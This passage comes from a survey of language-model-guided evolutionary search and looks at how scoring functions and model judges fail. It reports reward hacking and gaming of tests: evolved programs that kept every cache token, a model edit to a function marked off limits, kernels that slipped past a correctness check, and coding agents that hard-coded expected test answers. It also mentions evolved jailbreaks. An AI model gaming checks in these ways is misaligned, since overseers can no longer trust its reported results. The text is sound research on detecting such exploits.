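In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, *n* was 100 and *k* was 9, which gives an estimate of 3.8 percentage points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points on validation and lost 0.8 on new questions. On the mathematics problems, the estimate was 3.4 points, but the observed gain was 6.0, and it persisted on new questions. With 24 validation questions, as in the study by Lumer and colleagues, the HotpotQA estimate would be 7.7 points, with σ and *k* unchanged.

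The formula is a rough guide, because the prompts in a search are related and so their scores are not independent. But large validation gains can disappear on new data. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions and accepts only changes that raise a validation score, improved Qwen's HotpotQA validation score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a search that doubled a validation score from 0.40 to 0.80, while test scores across its tasks levelled off.

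More validation questions reduce the problem but require more runs. *ESPO* (2026) instead resamples the validation results 20 times to find the prompt that does well most reliably. It also reports that GEPA's prompts were on average 1.87 times as long as its own and less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues had praised GEPA's prompts for being shorter than prompts full of worked examples.

#### New tasks and new models

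Testing a prompt on unseen questions from the same source doesn't show how well it handles other kinds of questions. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that still do well on new questions from the original source but get worse on harder or slightly different tasks. These prompts often accumulate narrow rules that fit particular training examples.

A prompt can also fit one model too closely. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so some of GEPA's improvements transfer between models. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts evolved with DeepSeek-V3.2 helped that model most, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 a hand-written prompt beat them on both benchmarks. A designer who changes the model should therefore test the prompt again.

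#### Whether the labels measure the right thing

Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, used prompt evolution to automate the scoring of a psychological test. People complete sentences such as "I am...", and trained raters use the answers to assign a stage of adult development. The search evolved prompts that define indicators of maturity and kept those whose scores best predicted the raters' stages in a collection of about 44,000 completed sentences.

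The researchers then trained a classifier on the indicators and tested it with cross-validation on 851 people whose answers were not used in the evolution. It matched the expert's rating exactly in 86.1% of cases. In a blinded test on 47 people with a different rater, it matched 85.1%. Two leading language models given the full scoring manual matched only 40% to 45% of ratings.

This is good evidence that the evolved prompts reproduce the ratings. But Cook-Greuter, who developed this version of the scoring method, rated all 851 people herself, and she or her colleagues trained the rater in the blinded test. The high agreement therefore shows that the system can apply her method, but it would be just as high if the method were mistaken. Madl and Cook-Greuter likewise say it is a hypothesis for further study that their indicators reflect how adults actually develop. They also checked the indicators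 against personality measures that the search had never used.

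## Hand-written scoring functions and the programs that exploit them

A scoring function written as code can reward the wrong program, just as a set of labelled questions can reward the wrong prompt. Selection copies a program that scores highly by exploiting a gap in the function as often as one that solves the problem. A language model might find such gaps more often than random mutation, because it can read the task and reason about how the scoring probably works. But it might also avoid some of them, because it has learned what people usually mean by a request.

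### Exploits found by blind mutation

Karl Sims's falling creatures were one of many evolved candidates that exploited their scoring functions before language models wrote any candidates. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. They thought the most common surprise in the field was probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

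Several anecdotes concern GenProg, which repairs faulty code by mutating it and counting how many tests each version passes. The tests for one sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to the whole population. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none.

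In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The programs applied forces so large that the number overflowed and became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Fixing one flaw in a scoring function sometimes exposed another. Peter Krcah scored simulated creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The next creatures had a heavy top on a long pole, and they tipped over, swinging the foot into the air and raising the score nearly tenfold.

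The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they saw them. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test. Random changes and selection produced this behaviour, though it would look like deliberate deception in a program written by a language model.

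### Missing checks

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers, called the KV cache, take up a lot of memory for long prompts, so engineers write rules that discard some of them. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to evolve such rules. Each candidate program ranks the tokens and returns the ones to keep. The evaluator measures how well a language model finds information in long prompts using the reduced cache. With the full cache, the model scores 95.7.

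The team ran four searches of 500 rounds each from the same starting rule. Two of the searches produced programs that scored 95.6 under a setting that should have discarded 88% of the tokens. This seemed suspiciously close to the score with the full cache, so the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both programs had kept all of them.

The original code moved the best *k* tokens to the end of the list and then selected the last *k*. The model's edit deleted the five characters that made the selection, so the program returned the whole list. The surrounding code kept every token on the returned list, and the evaluator did not check how many there were.

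The team added a check that the number of tokens matches the budget. A program that fails it now counts as invalid rather than as a poor solution. The team also restored the missing step in both programs and retested them. Their scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 70.6 for the best existing rule in the same test.

A second exploit appeared in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073 the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the best rule the team had developed. In round 1,264 a new program scored 95.6, again almost the score with the full cache. The researchers found the same step missing, but this time the model had changed a function that they had marked as off limits. The prompt did not mention the markers, and OpenEvolve's code for applying edits did not enforce them. The team discarded the new program and reported the one from round 1,073. The researchers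 proposed that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked area, that the prompt explain the markers, and that the evaluator detect rules that keep everything.

Neither exploit required much insight. The team used a 35-billion-parameter open model, without reasoning in the longer search, and a random operator can also delete a short piece of code.

A missing case in the scoring rule can have the same effect as a missing check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the evolved jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success until the team changed it to count one as a failure.

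In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code, as reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Outside users could not reproduce the speedup, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company said it had made the evaluation code more robust and would revise its paper, according to a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

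Some kernels could get around the correctness check that Sakana's designers had written. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also produced an exploit that defeated a check. Poudel and colleagues noticed the exploits in their own work before publication because they knew the score with the full cache. A GPU kernel's speed has no such obvious upper limit, although Kowatek quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought Sakana should have been suspicious when its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results.

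### Approximate and noisy scores

An evaluator can include every necessary check and still measure the result inaccurately. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and described a "cheating phenomenon" in which some programs exploited approximations in a verifier, the code that checks a proposed construction. For example, a verifier may check whether a function is positive everywhere by testing a finite set of points, so a function that is negative between those points passes.

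The first problem the team tried was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. Mathematicians had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at selected points, and such estimates can be far off for a function with narrow spikes. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited this error and received an impossibly high score.

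Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only functions that are constant on fixed-width intervals. The area under such a function is a simple sum, so there would be little for a program to exploit. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on related problems.

An unexpected result may come from a researcher's mistake rather than an exploit. In another problem, the team believed it knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied an inequality and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that ruled out the rest. AlphaEvolve could not rule out some of those pairs. The team examined the polynomials and found that it had overlooked a consequence of one of its own conditions. It conjectured two inequalities from this result, which another mathematician later proved.

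Random variation in scores can also favour lucky programs, as it favoured lucky prompts. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs. Validation error fell sharply early in the search, but the team believes much of the drop came from lucky random starting values in training. The final design reduced the error on test data from 3.53% to 2.53%, about half the improvement the team thought possible and less than the search results had suggested. The team reduced the noise by training each design several times with different random starting values.

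### How one exploit takes over a search

One exploit can affect many candidates because the search uses scores to choose parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents write the changes. Vesper divides its programs among five islands of at most five each. In 70% of rounds, it draws the parent from the top-scoring fifth of an island, which is a single program when the island is full.

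Suppose one of the five programs in an island contains an exploit that gives it an impossible score. It becomes the parent in 70% of rounds at first, and more often once it has copies. If each of its offspring keeps the exploit and replaces a program without it, all five programs carry the exploit after about five more rounds on average. Vesper also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs, so the exploit could reach all five islands within four exchanges.

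An archive makes an exploit harder to remove. It keeps the best programs from being lost to a biased operator, but it also retains any exploit that scores higher than a valid program can. In MAP-Elites, the first exploit takes only one cell, but its variants can fill others.

When a foundation model does the mutation, exploits can also spread through its prompt. Systems like AlphaEvolve include high-scoring programs in the prompt as examples, so the model may reproduce an exploit from one of them in a program that does not descend from that example. A random operator can spread an exploit only by copying the code that contains it.

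### Countermeasures

#### Exact verification

Exact arithmetic prevents programs from exploiting rounding errors, but it is slow. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. A common compromise is to guide the search with rounded arithmetic and check only the final result exactly.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that tried to lower the best proven upper bound on the exponent, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound calculated with rounded numbers. At the end, the researchers converted the best solution to fractions and recalculated the bound in exact arithmetic. They replaced each logarithm, which usually cannot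 be written as a fraction, with a fraction rounded in the direction that kept the proof valid. Rounding errors therefore cannot make the certified bound false. However, a check made only at the end does not stop a search from spending time on false results.

Formal proof can extend a check to infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve found a construction of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over a family of finite number systems. The evaluator could test only some of those systems. A language model called Deep Think derived a formula for the size of the sets, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that Lean could check. This worked in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

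Exact verification confirms only the property that the designer specified. The cache programs that kept every token really did score 95.6, so a more precise calculation would not have caught them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three problems, accordingly leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

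#### Held-out tests

Hidden tests catch programs that fit the visible tests too closely. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well hidden tests detect exploits. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and let the agents read and edit the test files, but held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem. They also reviewed suspicious solutions by hand.

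On the 145 problems with fair tests, the hidden tests flagged six solutions from Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. Two of these were honest attempts that failed a hidden test. The tests also missed three shortcuts that passed every test case but did not solve the general problem. Several language models that read the code did better, and two of them made no errors on these problems, but the dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour.

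Hidden tests also miss exploits when they have the same gap as the evaluator. The faulty cache programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, although the search had used only part of it. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise. They suggest starting with a small run, finding out why these measures lag behind the main score, and repairing the evaluator before a longer run.

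Agents cheated more often when the tests were unfair. On nine further problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program on four of these nine problems and on one of the 145 fair ones. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Removing faulty tests may therefore prevent exploits as well as detect them.

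#### A second agent

Vesper has a second agent inspect each program after scoring. If this agent decides that a program exploits the evaluator, Vesper removes that program from the pool of possible parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the task of packing 26 circles, where the score is the sum of the radii. They ran each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens, and some versions let the agents consult a database of past attempts.

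| Model writing the programs | Database of past attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with detection | Best valid score without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without detection, the reported scores from the stronger model's searches exceeded ten billion. The best valid scores in the last column exclude anything above 3. The researchers applied this limit only after the runs had finished, so the exploits remained available as parents throughout those searches.

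Exploit detection did not raise the best valid score in any of the four comparisons and lowered it in three, although Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models make detection more necessary. With the weaker model, detection found nothing to remove and used up part of the budget. These results cast doubt on the claim that a single exploit makes the rest of a search meaningless. The islands may have preserved programs without exploits, or the good packings may have appeared before the exploits spread. All the scores without detection were close to the best known value, which left little room for improvement.

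Detecting exploits would probably matter more where false scores look plausible. A sum of radii of ten billion is obviously false, but a cache rule with a false score of 95.6 could pass for an excellent one. The share of flagged programs in the table depends on the judgement of a reviewing model, which can make mistakes.

### Whether guided search finds more exploits

The difference between Vesper's two models is the clearest evidence that reasoning ability increases exploitation. If the weaker model had exploited the evaluator at the lower of the stronger model's rates, the second agent would have flagged about 8 of the roughly 100 programs in a typical run, but it flagged none. This comparison covers two language models on one task, so it does not show how either compares with random mutation.

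Other evidence is mixed. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across the models they tested, and Anthropic's reasoning models exploited the tests less as they became more capable. The researchers caution that stronger models may cheat on harder problems than those in the benchmark. Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger reasoning models for writing mutations because they expect them to respect limits that the software does not enforce.

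Recent models appear to exploit evaluators differently. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many cases this year that look deliberate and premeditated. The exploits involve more steps than before, and some models reason explicitly about how the evaluation works. A random operator cannot plan like this, though selection can still build a complicated exploit from small changes, as it did in Ofria's organisms. The agents in Gabor and colleagues' tests used no evolutionary search, so their exploits came from the model alone.

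None of these studies compared how many exploits a language model and a random operator found with the same flawed evaluator. A model plausibly finds more per candidate, but a random search usually tests many more candidates. If a random operator found an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, a search of a million attempts would find about ten. A model that was 100 times as likely to find one on each attempt would find about one in 1,000 calls. Switching from random to guided mutation could therefore reduce the number of exploits in a run, even if each proposal is more likely to contain one.

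## Language models as judges of quality and interest

The scoring functions that programs exploited all measured something code can check, such as running time or a sum of radii. Nobody knows how to write code that measures whether a poem is good or whether a task is worth teaching a robot. Some designers have therefore described the quality they want in ordinary words and used a language model to judge it.

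Quality-diversity searches used to sort candidates by simple measurements, such as a robot's height or mass. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue that such measurements don't capture the moods and cultural references that matter in creative writing. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can detect some of these. ASAL and a replication of the picture-breeding website Picbreeder use image-and-text models in a similar role.

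### Evolving stories and poems

Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) is a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write the texts, score them and decide which cell each one belongs in. In one test, the search evolved short stories about a spy and a politician and sorted them by how happy or tragic the ending was:

1. Code picks a random story from the archive and puts it into a prompt as an example.
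2. A model with 13 billion parameters writes a new story.
3. A separate, fine-tuned model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the story is good and on topic. Code turns the probabilities of the two answers into a quality score of up to 1.
4. The same model judges whether the ending is happy or tragic, and the probabilities place the story in one of 20 cells.
5. Code applies the usual MAP-Elites rule to decide whether the story enters the archive.

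The researchers made the cells narrower near the ends of the axis, because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in the text. Their choice of axes also affected the stories. When they sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

Bradley and colleagues ran each method five times for 2,000 rounds. They added up the best quality score in each cell, and QDAIF had the highest total in every domain. One alternative, which kept the 100 highest-scoring texts without regard to variety, did not significantly outperform repeated use of a fixed prompt with three hand-written examples.

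In another test, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and assigned each to one of five genres and one of five tones. The best ratings in the 25 cells added up to 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 unguided poems and 99 for rewriting a single starting poem over and over. GPT-4 did about as well when the prompt asked for a randomly chosen genre and tone each time as in a search with the same guidance. Much of the gain therefore came from telling the model which kinds of poem to write, although the search kept an advantage with an older version of GPT-4.

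#### What human readers thought

The totals in the main test came from the same kind of model feedback that guided the search, so they favour QDAIF. Bradley and colleagues also asked six people to rate a sample of texts from 1 to 5 and assign each one to a category. Two people read each text without knowing which method produced it, though all the readers were co-authors or colleagues.

The table averages over three domains, with five texts per method in each. The combined score rises with the quality ratings and the number of categories readers found among a method's texts.

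| Method | Average quality rating | Combined score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with three examples | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Growing pool of examples, no scoring | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Pool of the highest-scoring texts | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |

The readers rated QDAIF barely above the fixed prompt in the combined score and below it in quality. These small differences mean little with only 15 texts per method, but the large advantage QDAIF had in the model's own scores mostly disappeared in the readers' ratings.

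The model sorted texts into categories about as well as a person would. It agreed with a given reader 73% of the time, as often as the two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the model agreed with them 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if that category was not the neutral one.

Quality was harder for the model to judge. Texts with higher model scores generally got higher ratings from people, but the two were unrelated among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some of these texts contained phrasing that raised the model's scores but not people's ratings. A search that keeps replacing texts with higher-scoring ones pushes its archive into this range, where the score is least informative.

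### Choosing tasks that are worth learning

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose training tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world. Such an agent could practise endless tasks, but most are impossible for it, already easy, or pointless. OMNI filters them in two steps.

Code measures learning progress in the first step. It tracks the agent's success rate on each task with a moving average, *p*_recent, and then smooths that again to get a slower average, *p*_gradual. Learning progress is

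LP = | *f*(*p*_recent) − *f*(*p*_gradual) |,

where *f* magnifies differences between low success rates. The code samples tasks with high LP more often. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a task also gets more practice when the agent is forgetting it.

Learning progress cannot distinguish a useful new skill from a trivial variation. An agent could keep making progress for a long time by learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four. So in the second step, a language model labels tasks as interesting or boring, and code multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If "collect five wood" and "make a stone pickaxe" start with equal weights and the model labels the first one boring, the agent will practise it about 0.1% as often as the second. The weight never falls to zero, so a wrongly labelled task can come back once the agent stops making progress on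 the others.

The prompt states that the goal is to learn as many "interestingly different skills" as possible. It describes the world and its objects, lists the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks to judge, and includes a few worked examples. Because the model judges tasks against the agent's current skills, a task that is interesting at the start becomes boring once the agent has mastered something very similar.

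#### Tests in three worlds

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players collect materials to make tools. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which required doing the same tasks more times, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid of rooms containing coloured objects, with 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions. AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

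The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall even though it spent little time on the boring ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle that used their own definition of interesting tasks, the results were almost the same, so the model's labels were good enough for this purpose. But they had made the boring tasks by repeating, combining or renaming the interesting ones. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise redundancy, which is only part of judging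 what people find interesting.

The AI2-THOR comparison does not separate the effect of choosing interesting tasks from the effect of choosing learnable ones. The baselines drew on random combinations of kitchen conditions, many of them too hard, whereas GPT-4 suggested tasks that were meant to be both learnable and interesting. GPT-4's estimates of difficulty were rough. In one example, the agent could recognise an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple, and GPT-4 proposed finding the coffee machine, picking up the knife and slicing the potato.

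### Writing new tasks in code

OMNI could choose only among tasks that its worlds allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also let the model write the worlds, as Python code for a physics simulator. The agent was a small wheeled robot modelled on R2-D2 that could move, turn and jump. An archive stored the tasks the agent had learned and those it had failed.

In one run, the archive contained a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, which the researchers had supplied, and a bridge with moving segments, which the system had generated. The robot could already cross both. A new task then went through these stages:

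- **Proposal.** Code picks a stored task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads them, including any failures, and describes a new task: to cross a rainbow bridge that has both gaps and moving segments.
- **Code.** A model writes the program for the world. For a bridge like this, the program places the robot at the start, moves the segments, rewards progress across the bridge and ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the program does not compile, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
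- **Interest check.** A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to be worth training on. If it is too similar, the system discards it and asks for another.
- **Training.** The robot starts with the skill it learned on the most similar solved task, in this case the bridge with moving segments, and practises the new one.
- **Success check.** A function that the model wrote along with the world tests whether the robot got across. It did, so the task entered the archive as a success.

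When the robot fails, the model revises the program, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the robot still fails after several revisions, the task enters the archive as a failure, which affects the tasks the model proposes later. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After it failed on terrain with obstacles, the model proposed a course with fewer obstacles.

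In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the interest check rejected only one. The proposal prompt already asked for interesting tasks, which may have prevented most uninteresting proposals.

To measure the effect of these judgements, the team removed both the interest check and the request for interesting tasks. In runs that skipped training and assumed every task was learnable, the full system produced a significantly wider range of tasks than this reduced version, as measured by their embeddings. It also produced more tasks that the agent could solve and that a language model judged interesting. This second measure is partly circular, because a system that uses a model's judgements of interest should score well when a model judges the results. The embedding measure is better evidence, though it measures only the variety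 of the tasks and not their value.

The researchers also asked 50 people to check the success function, and it agreed with them 72.7% of the time, so the archive probably recorded the wrong outcome in a substantial number of cases. A false success is the more harmful error, because the system would treat a skill the robot lacks as a stepping stone to harder ones.

### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

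OMNI-EPIC still trains a robot to find out whether a task is learnable. Testing a scientific hypothesis takes a laboratory experiment, which is far too slow to run on every candidate. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which models do most of the sorting before any experiment. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several agents based on Gemini propose, criticise and revise hypotheses.

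The loop closely resembles evolutionary search. A generation agent writes hypotheses, and an evolution agent combines and refines the best ones. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses to keep the collection varied. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a scientific referee would. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, sometimes through a simulated debate.

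The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a ranking. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected chance that A wins is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*_A), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the change. With *K* = 32, a win between two hypotheses rated 1,200 gains the winner 16 points. If a hypothesis rated 1,200 beats one rated 1,600, it gains 29. The rating depends only on match results, so it measures how a hypothesis compares with its rivals in the judge's opinion, and even a pool of poor hypotheses will have a top-rated one.

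The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the related objection that debates, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents "all reduce to one model grading another". In Co-Scientist, Gemini agents both write and judge the hypotheses, so the same errors may affect both tasks.

Google DeepMind's main safeguard is verification, which takes most of the system's computation and includes comparing claims with the literature and with databases of molecules and proteins. This should remove hypotheses that contradict known results, but it cannot settle whether a new one is true. According to the survey, laboratory work supported some of the system's hypotheses, which is rare for a system of this kind. Those experiments took place outside the tournament and covered only a subset of the hypotheses, so they do not show how well the ranking separates good hypotheses from bad ones. Nature Asia, reporting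 on the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, says the researchers intend a scientist to stay in the loop. The scientist therefore makes the final decision, but from a list that models have already ranked.

### Do models and people find the same things interesting?

OMNI's oracle comparison tested the model on distinctions that the researchers had built in. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with people. In the study, 63 people with college mathematics experience rated competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models each rated the same 18 problems 20 times.

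The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did. The set of questions was small and included a control question, "What is 28 + 13?", which probably made agreement easier.

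The models were much worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one set of ratings would have to move along the scale to match another. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Most models' ratings were between 15 and 22 points from the human ratings, with GPT-5 and o3 among the furthest. The combined ratings of four models came within 9.1 points of the human ratings. A search that uses one model as its judge would therefore tend to keep what suits an average reader and drop candidates that a minority would love.

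Models also linked interest to difficulty more closely than people did. The squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 for a typical person and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A search that used one of these models to find interesting problems might mostly find hard ones.

The reasons differed as well. The team asked 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement contributed to making a problem interesting. The participants' answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 attempts.

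The team collected problems written by three models, removed the invalid ones by hand and showed the rest to 30 new participants, who rated each model's problems at about 60 out of 100 on average. The models that had best matched people on human-written problems did not match them better on the model-written ones. Even the best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant in this small sample. In a search where a model writes the candidates, a judge's record on human-written examples may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will choose.

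### Biases that affect selection

A model judge may also favour certain candidates for reasons unrelated to quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists several known biases, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to change the verdict when the answers are reordered. When one model both writes and judges, a preference for its own output seems the most dangerous bias.

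A judge's preference for its own answers is not necessarily bias, because those answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements of the same answers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the win rate a judge gives texts from its own model family and subtracts the average win rate other judges give the same texts. The differences were small, and Qwen's win rate for its own family was 2.78 percentage points below the other judges' average.

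Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges were not told who had made each selection, they no longer preferred their own. When the researchers labelled the selections, the judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, whether or not the labels were true. A designer can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

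Language models prefer model-written prose in general, even when they are not told who wrote it. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and model descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. For products, every model chose the model-written description more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, while the models chose them 77% to 95% of the time.

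Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed these data to see whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. He modelled the share of choices as

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *a*ᵢ measures how attractive writer *i*'s texts are to every judge and *b*ⱼ measures how strongly judge *j* leans towards model-written text. The term γ applies only when writer and judge are the same model, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. Across the three datasets, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. The models thus shared a strong taste for model-written text, and any extra preference for their own was much smaller. The models are now old, with GPT-4 among the strongest, so the size of the effect may have changed.

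If the judge prefers what models tend to write, variation and selection may push the search in the same direction. Selection resisted the operator's drift in the worked example of transmission bias, but with such a judge nothing in the loop would. Using a different company's model as the judge may not help much, since the five models in this experiment had similar preferences.

Order effects were also large. In the 27 runs that Żatuchin could check, the typical judge decided 40% of items by position, choosing the text in the same position even after the order was reversed. Showing each pair in both orders, as Laurito and colleagues did, stops this bias from favouring either text, but it makes real preferences look weaker than they are. In a tournament that showed each pair only once, some hypotheses would win because of their place in the prompt.

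### Optimising hard against a model's verdict

A judge that works well on ordinary candidates may fail on the ones a search finds. Suppose one story in 1,000 contains some phrase that earns a near-perfect score from the judge, however bad the story is. A designer who checks ten stories by hand has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and will probably conclude that the scores are reliable. A search that generates 2,000 stories has an 86% chance of producing one. If it does, it will store that story and use it as an example when generating others.

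The QDAIF results fit this pattern, since model and human ratings agreed over most of the range but diverged among the top scores. This evidence is indirect, because the readers saw a limited sample of texts and the researchers did not identify the phrases responsible. Scores may also have clustered so closely near 1 that the remaining differences were noise.

Zhang and colleagues expect the same problem in OMNI if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model judges interesting, because the model's judgments might then stop being a good guide. OMNI mostly avoided this pressure in Crafter and BabyAI because the tasks came from a fixed list. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks, so it gained nothing by influencing the model's judgments.

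Optimising for a judge's approval does not always make results worse. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used quality-diversity search to evolve debating strategies under two criteria, with the same rules, pairings and number of rounds. One criterion rewarded a strategy for winning debates against other strategies, and the other rewarded teams for reaching correct answers. The study concludes that selecting for persuasion led to better generalisation. Competition may have helped, because an opponent can point out a bad argument, whereas QDAIF has no opponent to criticise a story. The debate questions also had correct answers, so the researchers could check the results independently of the judge's verdicts.

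### The case for a rough judgement

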